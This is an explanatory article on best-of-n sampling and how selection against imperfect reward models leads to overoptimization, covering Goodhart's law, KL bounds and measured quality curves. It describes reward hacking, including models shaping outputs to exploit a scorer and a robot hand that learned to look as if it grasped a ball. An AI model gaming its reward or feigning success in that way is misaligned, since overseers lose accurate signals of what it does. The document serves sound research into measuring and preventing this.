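# Best-of-n sampling, search budget and the exploitation of imperfect reward models

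## Choosing the best of many samples with an imperfect score

Best-of-n sampling is a method for improving a generative model's output without retraining the model. The model produces n candidate outputs for the same request, a scoring function scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring candidate. Engineers also call it reranking or rejection sampling. Because it needs only the model's outputs, a company can apply it to a rented model that it cannot modify. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that uses customer feedback to improve a third-party in-car assistant.

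The score is only an estimate of quality, so picking the highest-scoring of many samples selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to inflate a sample's score.

### The parts of the procedure

Suppose a user asks a language model how to get a red-wine stain out of a wool carpet, and the system generates n = 16 drafts. The model writes each draft one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so the drafts differ. Most recommend blotting and cold water, but one might recommend bleach, which ruins wool. The base distribution is the set of probabilities with which the model produces each possible draft, before any selection.

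A second network, the reward model, then takes in the question with each draft and outputs a single number. Developers usually build one, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which answer each person prefers. They then fit a scoring function r so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and two points to 88%. Only differences between scores carry information, because adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The network is often a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

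That number is the proxy reward, the score used to select an answer. The true reward is the quality somebody wants, which here means advice that removes the stain without damaging the carpet. The two can differ because the people who compared the answers chose the one that read better to them, without testing the advice on a carpet.

Nobody can measure true reward directly for most requests, so experimenters use a substitute: human judgment, questions with checkable answers, or a larger reward model in place of human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the training data for proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. This makes labels cheap but, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, so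 results measured against a gold model cover only part of the problem.

A verifier is anything that assesses whether an output, or a step in it, is correct. Trained scorers, software test suites and formal proof checkers can all be verifiers. When a system uses a verifier's result to select outputs, that result is the proxy reward.

Liu and colleagues write best-of-n as an argmax over the samples, meaning the sample with the highest score. Here, "argmax" on its own means the option with the highest score among all possible options, however unlikely the model is to produce it. For texts of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, best-of-16 chooses among 16 texts that the model wrote, while argmax chooses among all of the roughly 10^940 possible texts.

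### Where developers use it

The simplest use of best-of-n is reranking answers. OpenAI reports that in WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, choosing the best of 64 answers outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning, and that even choosing the best of four significantly improved human preference. Browsing may explain part of the advantage, since 64 attempts visit many more websites than one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that, under minimal conditions on the generating model and the reward model, a properly tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that its answers win.

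In programming, tests can provide part of the score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) describes a procedure that samples several software repairs in parallel, discards those that break the repository's visible tests, and uses an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. With this procedure, Claude Opus 4 scored 79.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 72.5% without it. Where no tests exist, a model can write them. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a system that samples N programs, generates M tests for each, runs every program on the pooled N × M tests, and keeps the one that passes the most. The pass count is still a proxy for correctness, because a generated test with a wrong expected output counts against a correct program, and easy tests fail to separate good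 programs from bad ones.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. A proof gets 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound with minor gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Their most compute-intensive search starts with 64 proofs of a problem and grades each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average grade, has the model revise them using the verifier's criticisms, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. This differs from plain best-of-n because later candidates are revisions of earlier high-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with human experts checking the top-scoring proofs.

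Developers also select outputs to train on. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes a system for suggesting search queries that generates 50 suggestions per input, ranks them with a reward model and fine-tunes on the best three. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) samples four reasoning attempts per query but filters them more strictly, so that only those whose final answer passes an automatic check can enter the training set. When outputs are used for training, an error in the score also affects the next model, which learns from it.

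### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Worry about optimising an imperfect measure predates language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. People now usually cite Goodhart's law more loosely, as the rule that a measure stops being reliable once somebody aims at it. Gao and colleagues call it overoptimization when further selection on the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

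*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure under that law, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is caused by noise. If the proxy equals the true goal plus a random error, selecting for a high proxy selects for both a high true value and a high error. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who is shorter. For the carpet answers, noise is anything that changes the score without affecting the quality of the advice, such as a pleasing phrase. Suppose quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A draft that scores two points above average then has an expected quality only one point above average.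 A higher score still means a better draft on average, so taking the top draft is still the right decision.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on the world. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many in one area that they alter the wind. Picking one of sixteen finished drafts does not change any of them, so best-of-n by itself should not cause it. Gao and colleagues, however, apply the label to reward models. In their example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this is a mistake about causes that makes regressional or extremal effects worse, because no one has intervened on anything. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since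 Gao and colleagues expect the effect to behave much like the regressional one.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras for the money. In best-of-n sampling, the second party would be a model that shaped its drafts to exploit the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not apply to models that could.

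### When the correlation fails at the extremes

Extremal Goodhart is the variant that matters most for large n, because selection alone can cause it and it can make the outcome worse in absolute terms. A correlation that holds among ordinary options fails among options with extreme scores. Garrabrant again uses basketball as an example. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. No one could have predicted this from the heights and skills of ordinary players.

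Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can happen. One is a change of regime, where a different process takes over beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so that its highest readings no longer track storm damage. The other is an oversimplified model, which fits well where there are data and badly elsewhere. Suppose that, in the carpet example, an answer of w words has quality w − w²/2000. If the human judges only ever saw answers of up to 100 words, the squared term is at most 5% of the first, and a reward model that simply counted words would rank every pair of those answers correctly. But quality peaks at 1,000 words and falls to zero at 2,000, while the word count keeps rising. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example of extremal Goodhart, and mention that in other experiments they had seen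 optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* also contains a small mathematical model that is, in effect, best-of-n. True quality and proxy score are correlated and normally distributed, and points outside a large circle around the average are excluded as impossible. The procedure draws n points and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At first, raising n improves both true quality and proxy score. With enough draws, though, the selected point approaches the point on the circle where the proxy score is highest, and true quality there is only average.

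How soon this happens depends on the correlation and the boundary. With a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius five standard deviations, expected true quality is highest, at about 2.7, when the winning score is about 3.7. Fewer than one draw in 9,000 scores that high. At a winning score of 4.5, expected quality has fallen to 2.0, but finding such a point takes more than 100 million draws. The full collapse does occur in this model, but only after an enormous number of draws. A different boundary could make it happen sooner, and for a real reward model nobody knows the boundary in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly argues that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up.

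### Edge instantiation

The limiting case of the extremal worry is argmax, which picks the highest-scoring option of all. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky hypothesizes that for most goals anyone might write down or teach, this option lies at an edge of the solution space, where it satisfies the letter of the goal but looks bizarre to the person who set it. The best-known illustration is his reply to Bill Hibbard, who proposed giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, learned from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the maximum would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces.

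The faces come out microscopic because maximising the number of smiles favours smaller faces, which leave room for more of them. Ambiguity alone would not explain the size, since an option drawn at random from everything that counts as a smile need not be tiny. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

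Patching one such failure tends to produce another. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent has to fill a cauldron and floods the building because its score rises with the amount of water. If its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. If they give it full marks for four buckets and no extra credit for more, it can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. A single stage of hard optimisation anywhere in the process may be enough to cause failures like these.

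These thought experiments concern highly capable agents, and Yudkowsky considers the problem much less severe for weaker ones. They also assume a search wide enough to reach extreme options. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring draft, but only from a handful that a language model was fairly likely to write about wine on a carpet. *Embedded Agency* observes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimising too hard leads away from them. Best-of-n starts from typical outputs, and raising n brings in rarer drafts. The protection is incomplete, since Schweisthal and colleagues found on school-level mathematics problems that accuracy can peak and then fall while the winning score keeps rising. It remains to be settled how much of the worry about argmax applies when n is finite and the options come from a model of ordinary outputs.

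## How much selection n samples can apply

In best-of-n sampling, n alone limits how far selection can shift a model's output. This limit can be calculated without knowing what the reward model has learned, because selection uses only the order of the scores. For example, doubling every score doesn't change which draft is selected.

Each possible output has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution with a lower proxy reward. An output with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model would write. If no two outputs tie, the rank of a single random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

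If we draw n drafts independently, each ranks below t with probability t, so all n rank below t with probability t^n. The winner ranks below t exactly when every draft does, so its probability of ranking below t is also t^n. Differentiating t^n gives the density of the winner's rank, n·t^(n−1).

With n = 4, the density is 4u³. It equals 0.5 at the median, so selection makes a median draft half as likely as before, and it equals 4 at the top. As n grows, the distribution concentrates near u = 1. Half of all winners come from the top 6.7% of the base distribution at n = 10, and from the top 0.7% at n = 100.

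This shift can reverse a comparison between two models. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, tested image generators on prompts such as "two flamingos and five pink rabbits". With one image per prompt, a version of the generator SD3.5-M trained further with reinforcement learning scored 0.235 on average, against 0.180 for the original. With the best of 128 images, the original scored higher, at 0.685 against 0.666. The training had improved typical images but not the rare best ones, which determine the score at n = 128.

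The winner's average percentile rank is n/(n+1), or 80% for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is also the winner's highest possible win rate against a single ordinary sample, as judged by the proxy reward. The opponent and the n candidates are all drawn from the same distribution, so the opponent is the best of the n + 1 samples with probability 1/(n+1). By this measure, most of the available improvement comes from the first few samples.

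### The amplification cap

Before selection, the density of ranks is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u. Since u is at most 1, best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely as before, however high the reward model scores it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same factor for any set of outputs by adding up the n equally likely ways one sample can beat the others.

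The cap also holds when single outputs have sizeable probabilities. An output that occupies the ranks from a to b has base probability b − a, and Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n returns it with probability b^n − a^n. This is at most n(b − a), which is n times its base probability.

Best-of-n can return an output from a given class only if at least one of the n samples belongs to that class. If the class has base probability p, the chance of returning one of its members is therefore at most 1 − (1−p)^n. This limit never exceeds np, and the two are close when np is small.

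An exploit is a kind of output that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose 1% of the carpet answers contain a confident phrase that makes the reward model score them above every other answer, whatever they recommend. Best-of-n then returns one of them whenever the n samples include one, which happens 15% of the time at n = 16, 63% at n = 100 and almost always at n = 1,000.

If the phrase appears in only one answer in a million, best-of-1,000 returns it about 0.1% of the time, and returning it half the time would take roughly 693,000 samples per question. The reward model's error is equally bad in both cases, and the results differ only because of how often the phrase appears in the samples. The benefits are limited in the same way, since a brilliant answer that appears once in a million samples is just as hard to find.

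If an exploit outscores most answers but not all, best-of-n becomes more likely to return it as n grows, then less likely. Suppose 1% of answers use the exploit, and their scores fall between the 98th and 99th percentiles. Best-of-n returns one of them with probability 0.99^n − 0.98^n, which peaks at about 25% near n = 69 and falls below 1% by n = 500. The higher-scoring answers that replace them could be better or worse.

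All these limits apply to one round of selection over complete outputs. A search that selects at every step can multiply the factors from each round.

### KL divergence and its correction

Researchers usually summarise the whole shift with the KL divergence. For each selected output, take the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplied its probability, then average over the selected outputs. (All logarithms here are natural.) The factor is n·u^(n−1), so its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

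log n − (n−1)/n.

OpenAI compares best-of-n with a cruder rule that draws at random from the top 1/n of the base distribution. That rule's KL divergence from the base distribution is exactly log n nats. The divergence for best-of-n is up to one nat smaller, because its highest-scoring sample sometimes falls below the top 1/n.

For large n, each doubling of the sample count adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the original model. Reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples per question, which is why OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimisation. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, can apply much more.

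Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL distance. Before that, researchers had treated it as exact for several years. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) uses it to assign 1.2 nats to best-of-8 and 5.2 nats to best-of-512, and Gao and colleagues computed their KL distances the same way.

Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n samples are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the good output's probability rises from 1/2 towards 1. Because that probability can at most double, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula keeps growing.

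| n | Formula, log n − (n−1)/n | True value with two equally likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.46 nats |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 0.69 nats |

The formula gives too large a value because it measures changes in rank. In the example, the good output occupies the upper half of the ranks, so the formula counts a move from rank 0.6 to rank 0.99 as a shift, although the user receives the same text.

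According to Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible outputs, no two share a score, and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution. A language model with a length limit never fully meets these conditions, but it comes close when the n samples are unlikely to include the same text twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 64, that is less than 0.01 nats.

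Long, varied answers such as the carpet advice easily satisfy this condition, but short factual ones do not. When Beirami and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at n = 20. They also constructed a case with five possible outputs, where the highest-scoring one had a base probability of 1 in 10,000. The true KL divergence levelled off early and rose again only around n = 10,000, when sampling began to find that output.

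Because the formula can only overstate KL divergence, published curves of reward against KL divergence make best-of-n look slightly less efficient than it is, which is harmless for most purposes. A bigger problem is that KL divergence is an average over all outputs, so it can be small even when a particular exploit becomes likely. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats, but it returns the 1% exploit most of the time. The cap and the base rate are more informative about a specific kind of output.

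### How fast the winning score rises

The results so far depend only on the order of the scores, but the size of the gain in score depends on their distribution. The usual starting point is a normal distribution. According to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (2019), the expected highest of n normal scores has no known closed form for general n. For large n, it approaches √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean.

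*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof that the expected maximum of n standard normal scores is at most √(2 log n). For any positive number δ, the value of exp(δ × score) for the highest score cannot be larger than the sum of these values over all n scores. Each term averages exp(δ²/2), so the sum averages n·exp(δ²/2). The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so taking logarithms and dividing by δ shows that the expected maximum is at most (log n)/δ + δ/2. This bound is lowest at δ = √(2 log n), where it equals √(2 log n). The proof doesn't require independent scores, so the bound also holds for drafts that resemble one another.

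The bound is loose at practical sample counts. At n = 10 it gives 2.15 standard deviations, while *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the exact value as 1.54. At n = 100 the bound is 3.03 and the exact value is 2.51. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides a much closer approximation for n up to 100 million, (0.2069·log log n + 0.942)^4. The formula gives 3.24 at n = 1,000, 4.3 at n = 60,000 and 5.7 at n = 100 million.

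The first ten samples gain about one and a half standard deviations. Ninety more gain roughly one more, and the next 900 gain less than three quarters of one. Gaining another full standard deviation beyond 1,000 samples per question would take about 60 times as many samples.

Mroueh bounds this gain in terms of the KL divergence. If the scores' tails are no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method of selection or training can raise the average score by more than σ·√(2·KL). Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, so the limit is 2.69 standard deviations, and best-of-100 achieves 2.51. Best-of-n therefore gets most of the gain possible at its KL divergence, at least in proxy reward.

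The highest score can rise faster with n if the score distribution has fatter tails. If scores followed an exponential distribution, the expected highest score would be 4.2 standard deviations above the mean at n = 100 and 6.5 at n = 1,000. The amplification cap and the KL formula would not change, since neither depends on the distribution's shape.

### Measuring the whole curve from one batch

The effect of selection on true reward has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from n alone. The obvious way to measure it is wasteful. An experimenter could estimate the average quality of best-of-64 answers by drawing 64 answers, picking the one the reward model scores highest, judging it, and repeating the process many times. Each repetition uses 64 answers to get one data point, and best-of-32 needs a fresh set. A single data point for every n from 1 to 64 would take 2,080 answers.

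An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021) describes a better estimator. It uses one batch of N answers, each with a proxy score and a judgment of its true quality. For every possible subset of n answers from the batch, it takes the true quality of the answer with the highest proxy score, then averages these values.

The average can be computed without listing every subset. If the N answers are sorted by proxy reward, lowest first, the answer in position i has the highest proxy reward in a subset of n only when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. This happens in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. That fraction is the answer's weight in the average.

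Suppose the batch contains three answers about cleaning a carpet, and a textile conservator grades their true quality out of 10. The answer with the lowest reward model score is vague and gets a 3 from the conservator. The middle one gives sound advice and gets an 8. The one with the highest reward model score reads beautifully but recommends hard scrubbing, and gets a 5.

| Answer | True quality | Weight at n = 1 | Weight at n = 2 | Weight at n = 3 |
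|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest proxy reward | 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Highest proxy reward | 5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Estimated true quality | | 5.33 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

At n = 2 there are three possible pairs. The middle answer wins one and the top answer wins the other two, so the estimate is (8 + 5 + 5)/3 = 6. Three judgments are enough for a complete curve up to n = 3, which in this case rises and then falls.

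The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, for every n up to N. It is noisy when n is close to N because the result then depends on very few answers, and on only one at n = 3 in the example. Experimenters reduce this noise by averaging over many questions. Wang and Ying drew 128 images for each of 800 prompts in one of their tests. Neighbouring points on the curve also share most of their data, so a smooth line is weak evidence that the estimate is precise.

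The quality judgments can also introduce error. The WebGPT team used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, in place of human judges. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The team expected the scores to be too optimistic for much larger n, because selection would eventually exploit errors that the two reward models share.

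## Measured curves of true quality against sample count

The first few samples usually raise true reward. At larger n, true reward may keep rising, level off or fall, and the turning point differs widely between experiments.

### Early results with human judges

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported an early measurement. OpenAI researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model and kept the highest-scoring one. They compared four scorers: three reward models and ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Human labelers then judged the selected summaries.

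Selection by ROUGE peaked at a smaller n than selection by any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower quality. Beyond the peak, the summaries it selected also got worse much faster. ROUGE carries some information about quality, but only enough to support a little selection. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained only on human examples, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

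A year later, the *WebGPT* team asked people to compare best-of-64 answers from its 175-billion-parameter model with single answers from the same model. People preferred the selected answer 68% of the time. By the reward model's own scores, the best of 64 would beat a fresh sample 98.5% of the time, so human judges confirmed only part of the improvement the scores indicated. Some of the shortfall probably comes from disagreement among people rather than errors in the reward model. In the summary project, even the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

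Compute also limits n. In the WebGPT experiments, a fixed amount of inference compute could go to either a larger model or more samples from a smaller one. A moderate amount of selection was most efficient. Efficient combinations included 4 samples from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion, and 64 from the largest.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to measure answer quality so that they could trace a curve over thousands of samples. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. In each of 100,000 pairs, the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as better. Gao and colleagues trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then shifted all scores so that unselected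 answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

As n grew, the average gold score of the selected answers rose and then fell, while their proxy score kept rising. A simple formula fitted the gold scores well:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the average gold score of the selected answers. Unselected answers average zero, so R is also the gain from selection. The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the base distribution. The constants α and β depend on the reward model.

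The term αd describes a steady rise. The winning proxy score also grows roughly in proportion to d, as it would if scores were normally distributed, so with αd alone the gold score would stay a roughly fixed fraction of the proxy score. The term −βd² lowers the gold score, slightly at first and then more steeply as d grows.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the d of the peak and therefore four times its KL divergence. The gap in sample counts is much larger, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The table shows the formula's predictions for a reward model whose gain peaks at 2 nats.

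| Samples n | KL divergence | Gain, as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 81% |
| 19 | 2 nats | 100% |
| 147 | 4 nats | 83% |
| 1,100 | 6 nats | 46% |
| 8,100 | 8 nats | 0% |
| 60,000 | 10 nats | −53% |

The curve is flat near its peak, so choosing an n moderately far from the best one loses little of the gain. In this example, any n from 4 to 147 keeps at least four-fifths of the possible gain. But at 8,100 samples the system does no better than returning its first draft, and beyond that it does worse.

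Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, which many curves could achieve. The formula must still fail at some point, because its predicted gold score falls without limit, while a model with a length limit has finitely many outputs and therefore a lowest possible gold score. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. A straight line in d looked right but predicted them poorly.

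### Effects of reward-model size, data and generator size

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with proxy reward models of different sizes, all trained on the same 90,000 comparisons. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. β fell as the reward model grew, so extra samples did less damage. Larger reward models also generally reached higher gold scores. The trend is regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size.

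The amount of training data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance, and selecting with them brought little gain. Above that, more data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.693. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

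*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extends the range to 300,000 comparisons, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and adds proxies trained on noisy labels. It fits the highest gold gain with the curve a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. On this curve, going from 600 comparisons to 4,800 adds 0.38b to the peak gain, and going from 38,400 to 300,000 adds 0.30b, so returns to data diminish slowly. The curve has no threshold near 2,000 comparisons, so the threshold that Gao and colleagues saw may be particular to their models. They found that larger reward models did not get past the threshold much sooner than small ones, but suspected that this result was particular to their setup, as it contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

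In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the size of the model generating the answers had little effect on when the gold score peaked. They compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy for both. The larger generator started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which for best-of-n means almost the same number of samples. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger generator did not seem to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. A second comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. Two generator sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are very small by 2026 standards.

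### What the gold model leaves out

The curves are smooth because they average over many questions. Results on a single question can be erratic, as Gao and colleagues show with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table lists the answer that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest at each sample count.

| Samples n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
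| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n selects the right answer, a sponge, at n = 10, but at larger n it selects answers with higher proxy scores. The gold model gives its highest score to one of these, the pothole. By the gold score, the best sample count for this riddle is therefore 30,000, though most people would choose 10. Both models overrate the pothole, so selecting it counts as an improvement in the experiment.

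Errors like this matter because the proxies learned from the gold model's labels and share its GPT-3 architecture. Where both overrate the same answers, the measured curve looks better than the true one. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not transfer to real use. Human labels can mislead too. In an example they cite, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

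The gold labels were also perfectly consistent. People disagree with one another and with themselves, so the same number of human comparisons would give a reward model noisier training data. This and the shared errors suggest that the turning points may come later in the synthetic experiment than in practice, although nobody has measured how much later. The rise and fall is unlikely to be an artefact of the gold model, since human judges saw the same pattern with ROUGE.

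### Recent curves on questions with known answers

When questions have known answers, a program can check whether the selected answer is right, so no gold model is needed. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and used the OASST reward model to select one. The table gives their results for plain best-of-n, the baseline for their own method of correcting the scores, on GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of reasoning tasks).

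| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The falls on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard are many times larger than the statistical uncertainty, which is at most about one percentage point. Two newer Skywork reward models of similar size also produced a rise and then a fall on GSM8K, and performed worse than OASST overall.

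The collapse on BIG-Bench Hard may have more to do with format than with reasoning. Many of the benchmark's questions are multiple-choice, so blind guessing would score far above 1.7%. On GSM8K, the prompt told the model to put its final number after a row of hash signs, and Yu and colleagues found that answers the reward model scored highly often ignored this instruction. If the same happened on BIG-Bench Hard, the checker would have rejected many answers because it could not find a result in them. The reward model would still be at fault for favouring answers that disobey the prompt, but the 1.7% score would exaggerate the decline in reasoning.

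With stronger reward models, true quality does not always decline as n grows. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) tested six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a public ranking. They used each one to score 10,000 existing answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. For each n, they simulated best-of-n 1,000 times by drawing from the 10,000 answers.

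In some settings accuracy kept rising with n, in others it levelled off, and in others it fell. The share of problems with at least one correct sample rose quickly in the examples shown, so correct answers were usually among the samples and the reward model failed to pick them. Declines were especially frequent with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, one of the six reward models. A high ranking therefore did not guarantee that accuracy would keep rising with n.

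### Why turning points differ so much

Yano and colleagues analyse best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect one. In this analysis, the curve depends on different properties of the reward model at small and large sample counts.

Adding a second sample can change the outcome only if one of the two is correct and the other is not. Accuracy therefore rises at n = 2 exactly when the reward model scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time. Almost any useful reward model does this on most questions.

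At large n, only the highest scores count. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the best incorrect answer eventually catches up with the best correct one. To a first approximation this happens at

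n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

The exponential makes n* extremely sensitive to small differences between reward models. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula gives n* ≈ 7. A standard deviation of 1.3 gives about 260, and 1.2 gives about 270,000, which moves the decline far beyond the number of samples anyone would draw. If the standard deviation of incorrect answers is below 1, accuracy doesn't decline at large n but approaches 100%.

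The formula is too rough to predict the exact peak. It marks the point where the two highest scores are about equal, ignores how common correct answers are, and relies on an approximation that is poor for small n. It agreed well with simulated data that met its assumptions. For the real reward models, Yano and colleagues found that correct answers had higher average scores and that the scores of incorrect answers usually varied more. The main exception was a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model. This suggests that many of the curves still rising at the largest n tested would eventually turn down, though possibly at an n far beyond any practical budget.

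Each question also has its own turning point, so the peak of an average curve depends on the mix of questions. The average can rise while quality falls on some questions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated robot tasks. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a physics simulator predicted and scored the result of each, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the scoring simulator, such as random shifts of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects.

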